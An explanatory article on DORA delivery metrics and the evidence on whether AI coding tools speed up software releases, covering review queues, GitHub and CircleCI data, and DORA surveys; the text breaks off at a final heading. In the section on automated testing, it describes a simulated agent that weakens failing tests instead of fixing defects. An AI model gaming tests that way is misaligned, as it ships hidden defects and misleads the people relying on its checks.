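# Measuring whether AI coding tools improve software delivery: delivery metrics, code quality and long-term studies

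## What do deployment frequency, change failure rate and the other delivery metrics measure?

Software delivery is the work of getting changes to a program from developers to users. Companies measure it to learn how quickly changes arrive and how often they cause trouble, and many now want to use the same measures to tell whether AI coding tools help. An AI coding assistant suggests or writes code while a developer directs each step. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a whole programming task, often to the point where its changes are ready for people to review. Both can produce code quickly, but that does not always mean a team ships better software sooner, so the amount of code written is a poor measure of whether they help.

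The best-known delivery measures come from DORA, a research programme that has surveyed software professionals every year for more than a decade. DORA was originally short for DevOps Research and Assessment. In DevOps, the people who write software and the people who run it share responsibility for both. According to RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025), Puppet Labs, which sold server-automation software, published the early reports, and Google bought the programme in 2018. Google sells AI coding tools and is a client of RedMonk, an analyst firm, so neither company is disinterested.

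### The path of one change

Suppose a developer at an online shop has to correct how the shop calculates delivery charges. The developer starts editing a copy of the shop's code on Monday at 9:00. By Tuesday at 15:00 the correction works, and the developer commits it. A commit records the change, its author and the time in the version control system, which keeps every past version of the code. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others review before it joins the main code.

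Automated tests now check that the correction works and that nothing else has broken. A colleague also reads the change, perhaps asks for alterations, and approves it on Wednesday at 16:00. The developer then merges it into the main code that the whole team shares (the "trunk"). This shop puts out a new version every Thursday at 15:00, so the correction waits until then. Putting a new version into use by real users is called a deployment, and the live system they use is called "production".

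If the new version turns out to overcharge customers, the team has to act at once, either by returning to the previous version (a rollback) or by deploying a small urgent repair (a hotfix).

Many teams have shortened this path. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014) describes two of the practices involved. In continuous integration, developers routinely merge their work into the trunk, ideally several times a day, and every change triggers quick tests. In continuous delivery, the team always keeps the software ready to release, so it can deploy at any time instead of waiting for a set release day. A coding agent can take over the edit, the commit and the pull request, but the change still has to pass through the remaining steps.

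### Formulas and clocks

DORA currently defines five metrics. In *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA at Google Cloud, sorts them into two groups: throughput, which covers how many changes reach users and how quickly, and instability, which covers how often deployments go wrong.

| Metric | Group | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Throughput | time the change starts running in production − time of its commit |
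| Deployment frequency | Throughput | number of deployments ÷ length of the period |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Throughput | time the service works properly again − time of the failed deployment |
| Change failure rate | Instability | deployments that need immediate repair ÷ all deployments |
| Deployment rework rate | Instability | unplanned deployments made because of an incident ÷ all deployments |

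**Change lead time** is measured from the commit. In DORA's *Survey Questions*, respondents estimate how long it takes "to go from code committed to code successfully running in production". For the delivery-charge correction, that is Tuesday 15:00 to Thursday 15:00, or 48 hours. The 30 hours between the first edit and the commit do not count. If an AI tool had cut those 30 hours to 3, and the shop could deploy on any day, customers would have had the correction 27 hours earlier, but the lead time would still be 48 hours. The metric therefore captures almost none of the work that AI coding tools most obviously speed up. It does include the time after the commit, so lead time rises if review queues lengthen because more code arrives.

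Lead time leaves out most of the time spent writing code, but many developers commit several times as they work, so counting from the first commit includes some of the writing. Teams that calculate lead time from their own records have to decide which commit to count from. Some teams combine all the commits of a pull request into one when they merge it, and a program that reads only the new commit's time will miss the whole review. DORA also has separate survey questions on how long code review takes and how long a proposed change waits for approval, which help locate a delay within the 48 hours.

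**Deployment frequency** is the number of deployments in a period, or equivalently the average time between them, regardless of their size. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* (2023) notes in a footnote that a team can often break one feature into many changes and deliver them independently. A team that ships a feature in ten pieces instead of one deploys ten times as often, which may be a better way to work, but users still receive the same feature.

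The starting point of **failed deployment recovery time** is less settled. Apache DevLake, an open-source tool that calculates these metrics from a company's records, counts from the deployment. In the example on its *DORA* page, a deployment finishes at 10:00, an incident follows at 10:20, and the team resolves it at 11:00, which gives a recovery time of one hour. In 2019 DORA still described the measure as starting when an incident is detected, according to a passage quoted in RedMonk's *DORA Report 2024* (2024). By that definition, recovery took 40 minutes, or less if nobody noticed the problem straight away. Either definition is defensible, but a company that switches between them partway through a comparison will see a false improvement or decline.

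**Change failure rate** (DORA now writes "change fail rate") is the share of deployments that degrade the service and need immediate repair, such as a rollback or hotfix. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) adds that the problem must appear after the change has landed in production, where users can run into it. If automated tests or a reviewer stop a bad change earlier, DORA regards that as the process working. Faulty AI-written code that reviewers catch therefore doesn't count towards the failure rate, although it takes up their time and may lengthen the lead time of everything else in the queue. Code that runs correctly today but will be hard to alter next year doesn't count either.

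**Deployment rework rate** is the share of deployments that are unplanned repairs. Steve Fenton of Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, gives an example in *The DORA 4 key metrics become 5* (2025), where a team that deployed 10 times, 3 of them unplanned, has a rework rate of 30%. Definitions vary slightly. Harvey ties the unplanned deployment to an incident in production, while DORA's survey question covers deployments made to fix a bug that users could see. A hurried fix to a misspelt button label would count under the survey's wording but probably not under Harvey's.

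### A service with 100 deployments

For example, a team might deploy a service 100 times in one quarter. Five of those deployments go wrong in production and need immediate repair. Four of the 100 are unplanned deployments that the team makes because of incidents.

- Deployment frequency: 100 ÷ 13 weeks, or about 7.7 a week.
- Change failure rate: 5 ÷ 100 = 5%.
- Deployment rework rate: 4 ÷ 100 = 4%.

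The four unplanned deployments were made to fix problems, whereas the five failed ones introduced problems. The two counts need not match, because a team can sometimes repair a failure without a new deployment, for example by switching off the faulty feature, and an old bug can surface and force an unplanned deployment when nothing recent has failed. RedMonk would expect unplanned deployments to outnumber failed ones in most teams, so this service is slightly unusual.

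All 100 deployments, including the four emergency ones, also count towards deployment frequency. DORA intends throughput to cover updates of any kind, whether planned or in response to a failure, so a team with more emergencies can look a little faster. Of this service's 100 deployments, 96 were planned.

The quarter's totals don't include lead time or recovery time. Lead time needs two timestamps for every change, and recovery time needs two for every failure. Both also have to be summarized, for example as a mean or a median. DORA noted in 2023 that people were unsure which of these the M in the old abbreviation MTTR stood for. The difference can be large. If four of the five repairs took 30 minutes and the other took two days, the median is 30 minutes and the mean is 10 hours.

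### How the definitions changed

Older studies and many company dashboards use earlier versions of these metrics, so the same name can refer to different quantities.

Puppet Labs' *2013 State of DevOps Report* presented four measures: deployment frequency, change lead time, change failure rate and mean time to recover. In the 2014 edition, with more than 9,200 survey responses, the researchers tried to combine them into a single score for "IT performance". They treated performance as a latent construct, something researchers can't observe directly but infer from several measures that move together, as they might infer job satisfaction from several survey answers. Three of the four measures moved together, but change failure rate did not correlate significantly with the others, and the researchers left it out of the score.

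Change failure rate continued to fit poorly with the other three delivery measures for a decade. DORA suspected that the survey form was the cause. Until 2023 it offered six bands beginning with 0–15%, so a team with a 2% failure rate gave the same answer as one with 14%. In 2023 DORA replaced the bands with a slider from 0 to 100%. The fit improved, but not enough for the researchers to combine all four measures into one factor.

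The same year, DORA narrowed the recovery measure and renamed it failed deployment recovery time. The old question covered any incident that affected users, so an earthquake that cut off a data centre counted alongside a bad release. The new one covered only failures caused by a change to the software. A team's recovery figures from before and after the redefinition are not comparable unless somebody recalculates them.

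In 2024 DORA added the rework rate. Its researchers had long suspected that change failure rate was a proxy for the amount of repair work a team has to do, so they asked about that work directly. Answers about change failure rate and rework were related, and together they formed a reliable factor. DORA also moved recovery time, which it had earlier counted as a sign of stability, into the throughput group. Fenton thinks this makes sense because a team with a short lead time can release a fix through its normal process without an emergency shortcut. He also defends the later change of label from "stability" to "instability" by comparing it to body temperature, where a fever shows that someone is ill but a normal temperature does not prove good health.

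The UK Health Security Agency's standard for its software teams, UKHSA's *DORA metrics* (2025), still lists four measures, including "time to restore service". Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, also traces separate measures of how well software runs once it is in use, starting with availability in 2018, which was widened to reliability in 2021. DORA's 2021 report called reliability the "fifth metric", a label Harvey now considers a mistake. The fifth delivery metric is the rework rate.

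### Do speed and stability go together?

DORA's most influential claim is that teams can release both quickly and safely. Many managers had previously assumed that teams had to choose between the two. DORA's *State of DevOps 2015* found that high-performing organisations deployed 30 times more often than the rest and had 60 times fewer failures. In the 2024 survey, the best group deployed 182 times as often as the weakest, and its change failure rate was 5%, compared with 40% for the weakest.

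Frequent deployment could plausibly make releases more reliable. Teams that deploy often tend to make small changes, which are easier to understand and test and leave less to search through when they fail. These teams also have to automate. In Fenton's example, deploying by hand is too slow for a team that wants to release daily, so the team automates deployment for speed and gets a more repeatable process as well.

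However, the surveys compare different teams at a single moment, using the teams' own estimates. Faster teams are also more stable on average, quite possibly because good testing and small changes improve both speed and stability. A team that becomes faster by some other means may not become more stable. In Puppet's *2017 State of DevOps Report*, low performers had improved their deployment frequency and lead time since the previous year, but they reported slower recovery and higher failure rates. The researchers suspected that pressure to deploy faster had led these teams to neglect quality.

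Other exceptions appeared in 2016, when the middle group had a worse failure rate than the lowest one, and in 2024, when the "high" group deployed more often than the "medium" group but had twice the failure rate, 20% against 10%. DORA wrote that speed and stability were still correlated, and Harvey explained to RedMonk that this held within each group even though the comparison between the groups showed the opposite. More than half of the teams in the 2024 survey showed a difference between their throughput and their stability, so DORA began to treat them as two factors. DORA said that whether more deployments or fewer failures is better depends on the application and on what its users expect.

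Teams can achieve both high throughput and high stability, and the two usually go together, but a particular team that adopts a new tool may not get both. DORA's 2025 data linked greater AI use to higher throughput and higher instability. Anyone judging such a tool therefore needs measures of both throughput and stability.

### One application, followed over time

DORA's main rule is to apply the metrics to one application or service at a time and compare it with its own past. Harvey warns against comparing a mobile app with a mainframe system, and against combining the figures of several teams or a whole organisation.

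Combining failure rates across applications can hide a decline in stability. For example, a hypothetical company has a mobile app with 50 deployments in a quarter, 2 of which fail (4%), and a mainframe billing system with 10 deployments, 3 of which fail (30%). The combined failure rate is 5 in 60, or 8.3%. In the next quarter, the app has 200 deployments with 10 failures (5%), and the billing system has 10 deployments with 4 failures (40%). Both applications have become less stable, but the combined rate has fallen to 14 in 210, or 6.7%, because the safer application now accounts for a larger share of deployments. AI tools make this more likely because teams rarely adopt them at the same pace.

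The performance levels that DORA used to publish (elite, high, medium and low) are a poor benchmark for similar reasons. Each year DORA used a statistical procedure to group similar survey responses, rather than setting thresholds, so the levels shifted. A change failure rate of 10% matched the high group in 2023 and the medium group in 2024, and in 2022 there was no elite group. In 2025 DORA replaced the levels with seven team profiles that also cover burnout, friction and other aspects of working life. Fixed targets persist elsewhere. The UK agency's standard, for example, marks a failure rate under 10% green and one over 20% red. Harvey advises against turning the metrics into goals, because teams then learn to game them.

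He also doubts that a team should start by building elaborate data collection, and suggests a conversation and DORA's short online questionnaire instead. That is reasonable for a team looking for its worst bottleneck, but too coarse for a study of AI tools. DORA's survey records lead time in bands, one of which runs from a day to a week, so a drop from six days to two would not show up. Detecting a change of that size requires telemetry, the data that development tools record automatically.

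Even exact figures don't show what caused a result. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) gives the example of a low deployment frequency, which might come from old shortcuts in the code, bureaucracy or exhausted staff. If the service with 100 deployments makes 130 in the quarter after its team adopts a coding agent, the increase could come from the agent, from two new colleagues or from a decision to stop deploying only on Thursdays.

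## Why can developers write more code while the team releases little more software?

A coding agent speeds up only part of the process of getting a change from the first edit to users. For the online shop's delivery-charge correction, an agent that makes editing ten times faster cuts the total time only from 78 hours to 51. While the shop deploys only on Thursdays, the agent doesn't shorten the total time at all.

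When all developers write code faster at once, more changes reach the reviewers, test machines and release process. The capacity of all three stays the same, so changes wait longer.

### The review queue

Suppose a team has one reviewer, who can handle 10 pull requests a day on average, and its developers open 8 a day. A queue will still form, because pull requests arrive unevenly and some take much longer to review than others. If three arrive within an hour after a quiet morning, the reviewer cannot go back and use the morning's idle time to review them, so some have to wait.

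Queueing theory has a simple formula for the delay when arrivals and review times are random and one "server" (here, the reviewer) handles everything:

mean time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Time in the system includes both the wait and the review itself. A new pull request finds, on average, N others in the system. Each review takes an average of 1/capacity of a day, so the new pull request's mean time in the system is (N + 1) ÷ capacity. By Little's Law, N equals arrivals × mean time, and substituting this for N gives the formula. With 8 arrivals a day and a capacity of 10 reviews a day, N is 4, so the four reviews already in the system plus the new one take half a day on average.

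| Pull requests arriving per day | Mean time in the system | Mean number in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 12 | no stable value | grows by 2 a day |

Increasing pull requests from 8 to 9.5 a day, or 19%, quadruples the delay. At 12 a day, the formula no longer applies because the reviewer never catches up. After 20 working days, about 40 pull requests are waiting, which is four days of review work. The team is writing 50% more changes than it did at 8 a day but finishing only 25% more, or 10 a day, and writing even faster would not increase the number it finishes.

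Real teams differ from this model in several ways. Most have more than one reviewer, but each knows only part of the code, so one may be overwhelmed while another is free. Agents can open many pull requests at once, which makes the queue longer than the formula predicts. Some pull requests need a second review. Reviewers usually write code too, which takes time away from reviewing. The formula also gives a long-run average, so a team that moves from 8 arrivals to 9.5 may take many weeks to reach the two-day delay. Most importantly, the formula assumes a steady review pace, but a reviewer facing 40 open pull requests may start to skim.

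*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) simulates a team of eight developers over a working year, following each change through writing, review, testing, deployment and repair. One version has two reviewers, weak tests and a deployment every 16 working hours. The other has four reviewers, strong tests, smaller changes and a deployment every two hours. Alenezi assumes that AI cuts the time to write a change by 40%, but that AI-written changes are 50% larger than human ones and, for their size, contain 35% more defects and take 30% longer to review.

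When AI wrote three quarters of the changes, the weaker team's median lead time rose from 15.7 to 17.4 working hours. Its planned deployments stayed at 2.5 a week because the schedule did not change. Its total deployments rose from 3.6 to 5.2 a week, but all of the increase was unplanned repairs. The stronger team had spare review capacity, and its lead time fell from 5.6 to 4.9 hours. When AI wrote all the changes, the weaker team's reviewers reached their limit, and the average wait for review rose from 2.8 to 72 hours.

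These results depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured any of its AI parameters directly, so Alenezi reran it with 600 combinations of parameter values. AI-written code shortened lead time in 57% of runs for the stronger team and 13% for the weaker one.

In the main version, developers have an endless list of work and start a new change as soon as they finish the last. Alenezi also tried a version in which AI cuts the time spent writing code but developers start no more changes than before. The load on the review queue then did not increase, and the weaker team's lead time fell by 2.5%. This kind of queue therefore forms only if developers use the time they save to open more pull requests, as most companies that buy the tools presumably hope they will.

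### Larger changes and unfinished work

The queue can lengthen even if the number of pull requests stays the same. Suppose the example team still opens 8 a day, but each now takes a fifth longer to review. The reviewer's capacity falls from 10 a day to 8.3, and the average time from opening a pull request to finishing its review rises from half a day to three days.

AI tools can have this effect because they make it easy to produce a lot of code for one task. In Alenezi's model, a change that is 50% larger takes about a third longer to review. With the extra effort of checking AI-written code, the reviewer spends about 1.7 times as long on it. Alenezi also separated the causes of the weaker team's longer lead time. Larger changes added about 8% and the extra checking 6.5%, while the faster writing took off less than 5%. (Writing time matters a little here because developers in the model make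 their first commit halfway through the work.)

When a team has more unfinished work but completes changes at the same rate, each change takes longer. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) illustrates this with Little's Law. If a team finishes 10 changes a week and has 20 in progress, each change takes two weeks on average. If AI lets the team work on 40 changes at once and it still finishes 10 a week, each takes four weeks.

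The law describes the delay but doesn't explain why the team finishes no more than before. One reason is that developers lose time switching between half-finished tasks. Another is that while a pull request waits, colleagues merge other changes into the trunk, some of which touch the same lines. The author then has to reconcile the two versions, and the tests have to run again. This happens more often as the queue grows, so reviewers and developers spend part of their time keeping old work up to date.

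Release schedules have a similar effect. If a team deploys every Thursday and starts merging twice as many changes, each deployment contains twice as many. Its deployment frequency stays the same, although users receive more changes. When a deployment fails, the team has more changes to check for the cause. Alenezi's model adds 10% to the time needed to diagnose a failure for every extra change in the deployment.

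### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the extra code ends up in released software by studying more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting and reviewing code. Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells the Copilot coding tools, gave the economists data on who used Copilot and when. To identify users of other tools, they looked for traces in public projects, such as the configuration file that Anthropic's Claude Code reads.

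They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. Comparing developers within the same year would have been risky because many apparent non-adopters were probably using AI without leaving a public trace. The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which the developer supervises in real time; and autonomous agents, which work alone and return a pull request.

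| Weekly activity | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Combined, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

The combined column adds up the estimates for the three generations. The autocomplete estimates come from people who adopted Copilot in 2022 and the other two from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers raised its commits by 180%. The 30% for releases includes no contribution from autonomous agents, because those agents could not publish releases themselves.

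Demirer and colleagues explain the decline from row to row as a "weak link" effect. Each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, and plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. In their model, if the earlier stage delivers A times as much while human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by the factor

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

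Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0 the two are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and the formula predicts that this would multiply files changed by 1.54, close to the measured 1.51. With human effort fixed, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%.

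The economists call their model highly stylized, and they chose its two parameters to fit a handful of numbers, so its close match to the data is only weak support for it. The evidence for the decline itself is stronger. To check whether their results only reflected people adopting tools at busy times, they ran the same comparison on Docker, a widely used non-AI tool for packaging software. Docker adopters increased their commits by 23%, compared with 109% for adopters of interactive agents.

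The release figure is the least certain in the table. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, roughly one in eight of the sample. It also varies by tool, from 29% for Claude Code to about zero for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex. A release on GitHub is a packaged version with a number and a list of changes. A project on a monthly schedule will still publish one release a month after adopting AI, even if each contains twice as many features. The 30% may therefore understate how much more software reached users. The data also come from public projects, which leaves out most commercial software.

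CircleCI sells continuous-integration pipelines, the automated systems that build and test each code change, to commercial teams. For *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), it analysed 28.7 million pipeline runs from September 2025 and compared them with the year before. For the median team, runs on feature branches, the separate copies in which developers prepare their changes, rose 15%, while runs on the main branch, which the whole team shares, fell 7%. At the 90th percentile of teams, feature-branch runs rose 49% and main-branch runs 1%. Both grew strongly only at the top 5%, by 85% and 26%.

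The pattern resembles the one on GitHub, but it needs careful interpretation. Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that a pipeline run is neither a deployment nor a finished feature, and that only activity on the main branch reveals much about delivery. A developer or agent who corrects a pull request ten times can trigger ten runs on a feature branch for a single change. A team that merges larger changes will have fewer runs on main for the same amount of code. The percentages also compare one year's ranking with the next rather than following particular teams, and they cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes.

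CircleCI concludes that testing and integration are now the main bottleneck, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it offers a product that automates them. Even so, the decline on the median team's main branch is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has made the typical team deliver much faster.

### When pull requests outgrow reviewers

Neither dataset shows what happens inside a company when the queue builds up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company sells software to other businesses and gave its developers AI coding tools with no spending limit. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double merged pull requests per person within a year. The researchers, none of whom worked for the company, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers.

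The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same (a difference-in-differences design). Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at the same time, and the data are not sufficient to determine how much of it was due to AI.

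The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target that counts pull requests gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The company's developers also opened 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. If the example team's numbers grew by the same factors, it would receive about 25 pull requests a day but could review only 15, so its backlog would grow by 10 a day.

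The company avoided that backlog by changing how it reviewed. The share of pull requests covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, but approved about twice as many without commenting. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, so by these figures the number on which a person commented grew about 1.7 times.

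Waiting times followed the same course. He and colleagues measured the time from first commit to merge. The threshold for the slowest tenth of changes rose during 2025 to a peak near 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests on which a person had commented, it peaked near 114 hours and then stayed around 73, above the 63 hours before the surge. The overall figure improved because a growing share of changes skipped careful human review.

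The company is a favourable case for AI tools because it had unlimited tool budgets and many new projects. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be chance. The study also tracks code only until it is merged, with no data on deployments or releases, so it cannot show whether customers received twice as much software.

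### Would automated review and testing close the gap?

Some people expect the gap between code and releases to be temporary. They argue that AI sped up writing code first, and that reviewing, testing and deploying will speed up too once AI does them.

In Demirer and colleagues' data, interactive agents raised releases by twice as much as autocomplete did. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, presumably because the agents open the pull requests themselves. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards the release and that the gap between code written and software released may narrow. Alenezi also simulated agents that test changes, repair failed test runs, run deployments and help diagnose failures. With these agents, the weaker team's planned deployments rose from 2.5 to 4.0 a week. Its lead time fell by 22% and stayed below the original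 level even when AI also wrote three quarters of the changes.

Alenezi's agents do well partly because the model assumes that they can cut the time between deployments by up to half. They also create a new risk, because an agent that has to make a failing test pass may weaken the test instead of fixing the defect. Strong tests detect more defects, so they create more chances for this to happen. With a 15% chance for each detected defect, the stronger team's failed deployments rose from 0.31 to 0.41 a week.

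CircleCI's later figures partly test the optimistic view, because testing improved during 2026. According to CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026), the share of successful runs on the main branch rose from 70.8% to 76.7% in a quarter. By October, CircleCI's newsletter, Confident Commit, reported that teams were also repairing broken main branches sooner. Yet the median main-branch workflow still ran about 1.7 times a day, the same as in the second quarter. Since the first quarter, the number of workflows active on a typical day had grown 40% on feature branches and 17% on main. If failing tests had been the only obstacle, more changes should have reached the main branch once the tests recovered. The newsletter suggests that companies are using their new capacity to start more work instead of finishing more.

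Automated review can shorten the queue, but how much depends on which pull requests still need a person. Suppose the example team receives 12 pull requests a day and lets an automated reviewer approve the simplest 60%. The remaining 4.8 a day are harder and take twice as long to review, so the human reviewer can handle only 5 a day. The formula then gives a mean time of five days, ten times the half-day delay before AI. If the automated reviewer approves 75%, only 3 a day need a person, and the mean time falls back to half a day. The delay depends heavily on how much code a company is willing to release without anyone reading it closely.

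Companies seem increasingly willing to merge code that nobody but its author has reviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, a share that barely changed from early 2024 onwards. For pull requests with traces of AI, the share was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few very active people account for much of it. Among "fleet operators", contributors who run many agents, the share was only about 50% before agentic tools came into use and later fell below 30%, so agents cannot be the whole explanation for the low share.

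The optimists are probably right about the queue. Companies can automate much of the work between writing code and releasing it, and some already do. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which problems human reviewers would have caught and whether anyone still understands the code afterwards.

Even when teams release more software, people may not use more of it. Demirer and colleagues found that developers added about 100,000 new apps to Apple's App Store in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month before agents spread. Together, each month's new apps still received roughly the same number of ratings in their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The economists could not tell whether the extra apps were worse or whether users had no more attention to give.

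## What have surveys and company data found about delivery metrics after AI adoption?

Pull requests and test runs happen before users get a new version. Evidence about releases themselves comes mainly from DORA's yearly surveys and from companies that collect telemetry from their customers' development tools. The most recent figures from both suggest that delivery has become faster and releases less reliable. The two sources differ on the size of these changes, and they provide only weak evidence of how much AI caused either one.

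### A link that reversed in a year

DORA estimated from its 2024 survey that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% more instability. For a team with a 5% change failure rate, a 7.2% increase would raise the rate to about 5.4%, or one more failed deployment in every 280. This conversion is rough because DORA's instability score also includes rework.

The direction of the result attracted more attention than its size. Google sells AI coding tools, yet its own research programme had found that people who used AI more reported slower and less stable delivery. Gene Kim, who worked on the 2013 survey, called this "the DORA 2024 anomaly" in his foreword to the 2025 report. Kim has co-written a book in favour of coding by conversation with an AI, and he thinks companies without fast tests and independent systems fare badly with the tools. He cites a pilot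 at Adidas in which teams that got quick feedback and could work independently increased their commits, pull requests and speed of delivering features by 20% to 30%. Teams whose work depended on the company's central business-planning software gained little or nothing. He also reports that Booking.com developers who had learned to give the tools clearer instructions produced up to 30% more pull requests. Neither account covers failed deployments, so neither helps to explain the 7.2%.

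DORA ran the survey again from 13 June to 21 July 2025 and received nearly 5,000 responses from more than 100 countries. This time, people with higher AI adoption reported higher throughput, but still higher instability. They also reported better product performance and spending more of their time on valuable work. In 2024, DORA had found no link between AI adoption and product performance, and a negative link between AI adoption and time spent on valuable work.

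DORA's researchers suspect that people and companies had adapted, since developers had another year to learn where AI helps and companies had another year to reorganise. Suppliers had also improved their models. Harvey told TechTarget (2025) that he was not surprised to see throughput improve first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second. His explanation is plausible, but it assumes that instability will fall in time, and neither survey showed any sign of that. DORA acknowledges that its data are poorly suited to explaining why only some links changed.

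### How the 2025 estimate works

Nine in ten respondents already used AI at work, so a comparison of users with non-users would have left DORA with a small and unusual group of non-users. It built a score for the degree of adoption instead. The score combines three questions about the previous three months:

- how much the person relied on AI at work;
- how much the person trusted the quality of its output;
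- how often the person turned to AI when facing a problem or a task (DORA calls this "reflexive use").

Each respondent tended to give similar answers to the three questions, so the researchers treated the answers as signs of a single underlying trait, much as DORA treats its delivery measures. They also wanted a score that did not rise just because someone has a coding job. A manager who constantly uses a chatbot to draft plans can therefore score as high as a developer who uses AI to write most of a program. The score does not measure how much AI-written code reaches production. It also mostly reflects older ways of working with AI, since 61% of respondents in mid-2025 never used "agent mode", in which AI works largely unsupervised.

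The delivery outcomes are scores too, which DORA builds from each person's answers about the five delivery metrics.

DORA then has to separate the effect of AI adoption from the effects of other differences between heavy and light users. The researchers draw a diagram of what they believe causes what and use it to decide which traits to adjust for. In the simplified example in their methodology chapter, a person's experience, the resources available and the stability of the company's priorities all influence both AI adoption and the person's effectiveness. Suppose well-funded teams buy better AI tools and also have better test systems. In a plain comparison, the benefit of the test systems would look like a benefit of AI. The adjusted analysis compares heavy users with light users who have similar resources.

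DORA demonstrates the procedure on artificial data it generates, so the right answer is known. If a method fails on such data, nobody should trust it on real survey answers. Success shows only that the method works when the causal diagram is correct, and the data cannot confirm that the diagram includes every important cause.

The results come out as standardised effects. A standard deviation is a common measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average, and DORA expresses both adoption and outcome in these units:

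predicted difference in outcome = β × difference in AI adoption

If β for instability is 0.1, someone whose AI adoption is one standard deviation above average will tend to report instability 0.1 standard deviations above average. If the scores follow a bell curve, that moves a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. DORA's estimates for all ten outcomes are below about 0.2. AI adoption has the strongest link with individual effectiveness, followed by instability. Throughput ranks seventh, and burnout and friction show no clear link.

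Each estimate has an 89% credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 89% probability if the model's assumptions hold. The 89% level is an arbitrary convention from *Statistical Rethinking*, a textbook DORA's researchers rely on, and it gives intervals nearly a fifth narrower than the more familiar 95%. The interval reflects uncertainty from the limited number of answers, but it doesn't account for a cause missing from the diagram or for people misjudging their own team's failure rate.

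To keep the questionnaire short, DORA randomly assigned each respondent to one of four overlapping versions, so some estimates are based on fewer than the nearly 5,000 people surveyed.

### Which causes fit the pattern

In 2024, DORA wrote about the "effects" of AI. In 2025, its researchers wrote about comparisons instead, because they did not want to imply that they understood the underlying causes. They write that if two people share the same traits, environment and processes, the one with higher AI adoption will on average report more of a given outcome. In the executive summary, however, they use causal wording, writing that "AI adoption now improves software delivery throughput".

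Several causes could produce the same pattern. AI may speed up delivery and cause more failures. Teams that already deliver quickly may adopt new tools more readily. Managers who press for speed may demand both more AI use and hurried releases, which would link AI to instability even if AI-written code were no worse than other code. A team with frequent failures may also turn to AI for help with repairs. DORA can adjust only for traits it asked about, and a survey taken at one point in time can't show whether the AI use or the failures came first.

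The score also measures one person's AI use, while throughput and instability describe the application that a whole team maintains. If someone who rarely uses AI has colleagues who use it all day, the survey could record low adoption beside delivery results that AI had strongly influenced. Such mismatches usually make a link look weaker than it is, so the small effects in DORA's chart do not prove that the true effects are small.

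The change from 2024 to 2025 is harder still to interpret, because DORA surveyed different people and redesigned its measure of adoption. The share of respondents who use AI at work also rose from 76% to 90%. Those who scored lowest on adoption in 2025 could include unusually many people who work on old systems or in heavily regulated firms, where releases are slow for other reasons. Heavier users would then look faster by comparison, even if no team had sped up. DORA's explanation, that people had learned to use the tools, may still be right, but testing it requires following the same teams over time.

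Another weakness is that the surveys rely on people's answers about their own teams. According to *Highlights from the 10th DORA report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2024), respondents include managers and senior executives as well as developers, and not all of them will see how often a deployment fails. DORA cites a trial by the research organisation METR in which AI slowed developers down by 19% while they believed it had made them 20% more efficient.

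This weakness affects the two main findings differently. Trust in AI is part of the adoption score, and people who trust AI may also view their work more favorably, which could inflate the link with throughput. That bias can't easily explain why the same people report more failures and unplanned repairs. The instability result also appeared in both surveys and runs against Google's commercial interest. It is the more credible finding, although it comes from comparing people and doesn't measure the effect of AI.

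### Can faster repairs make up for more failures?

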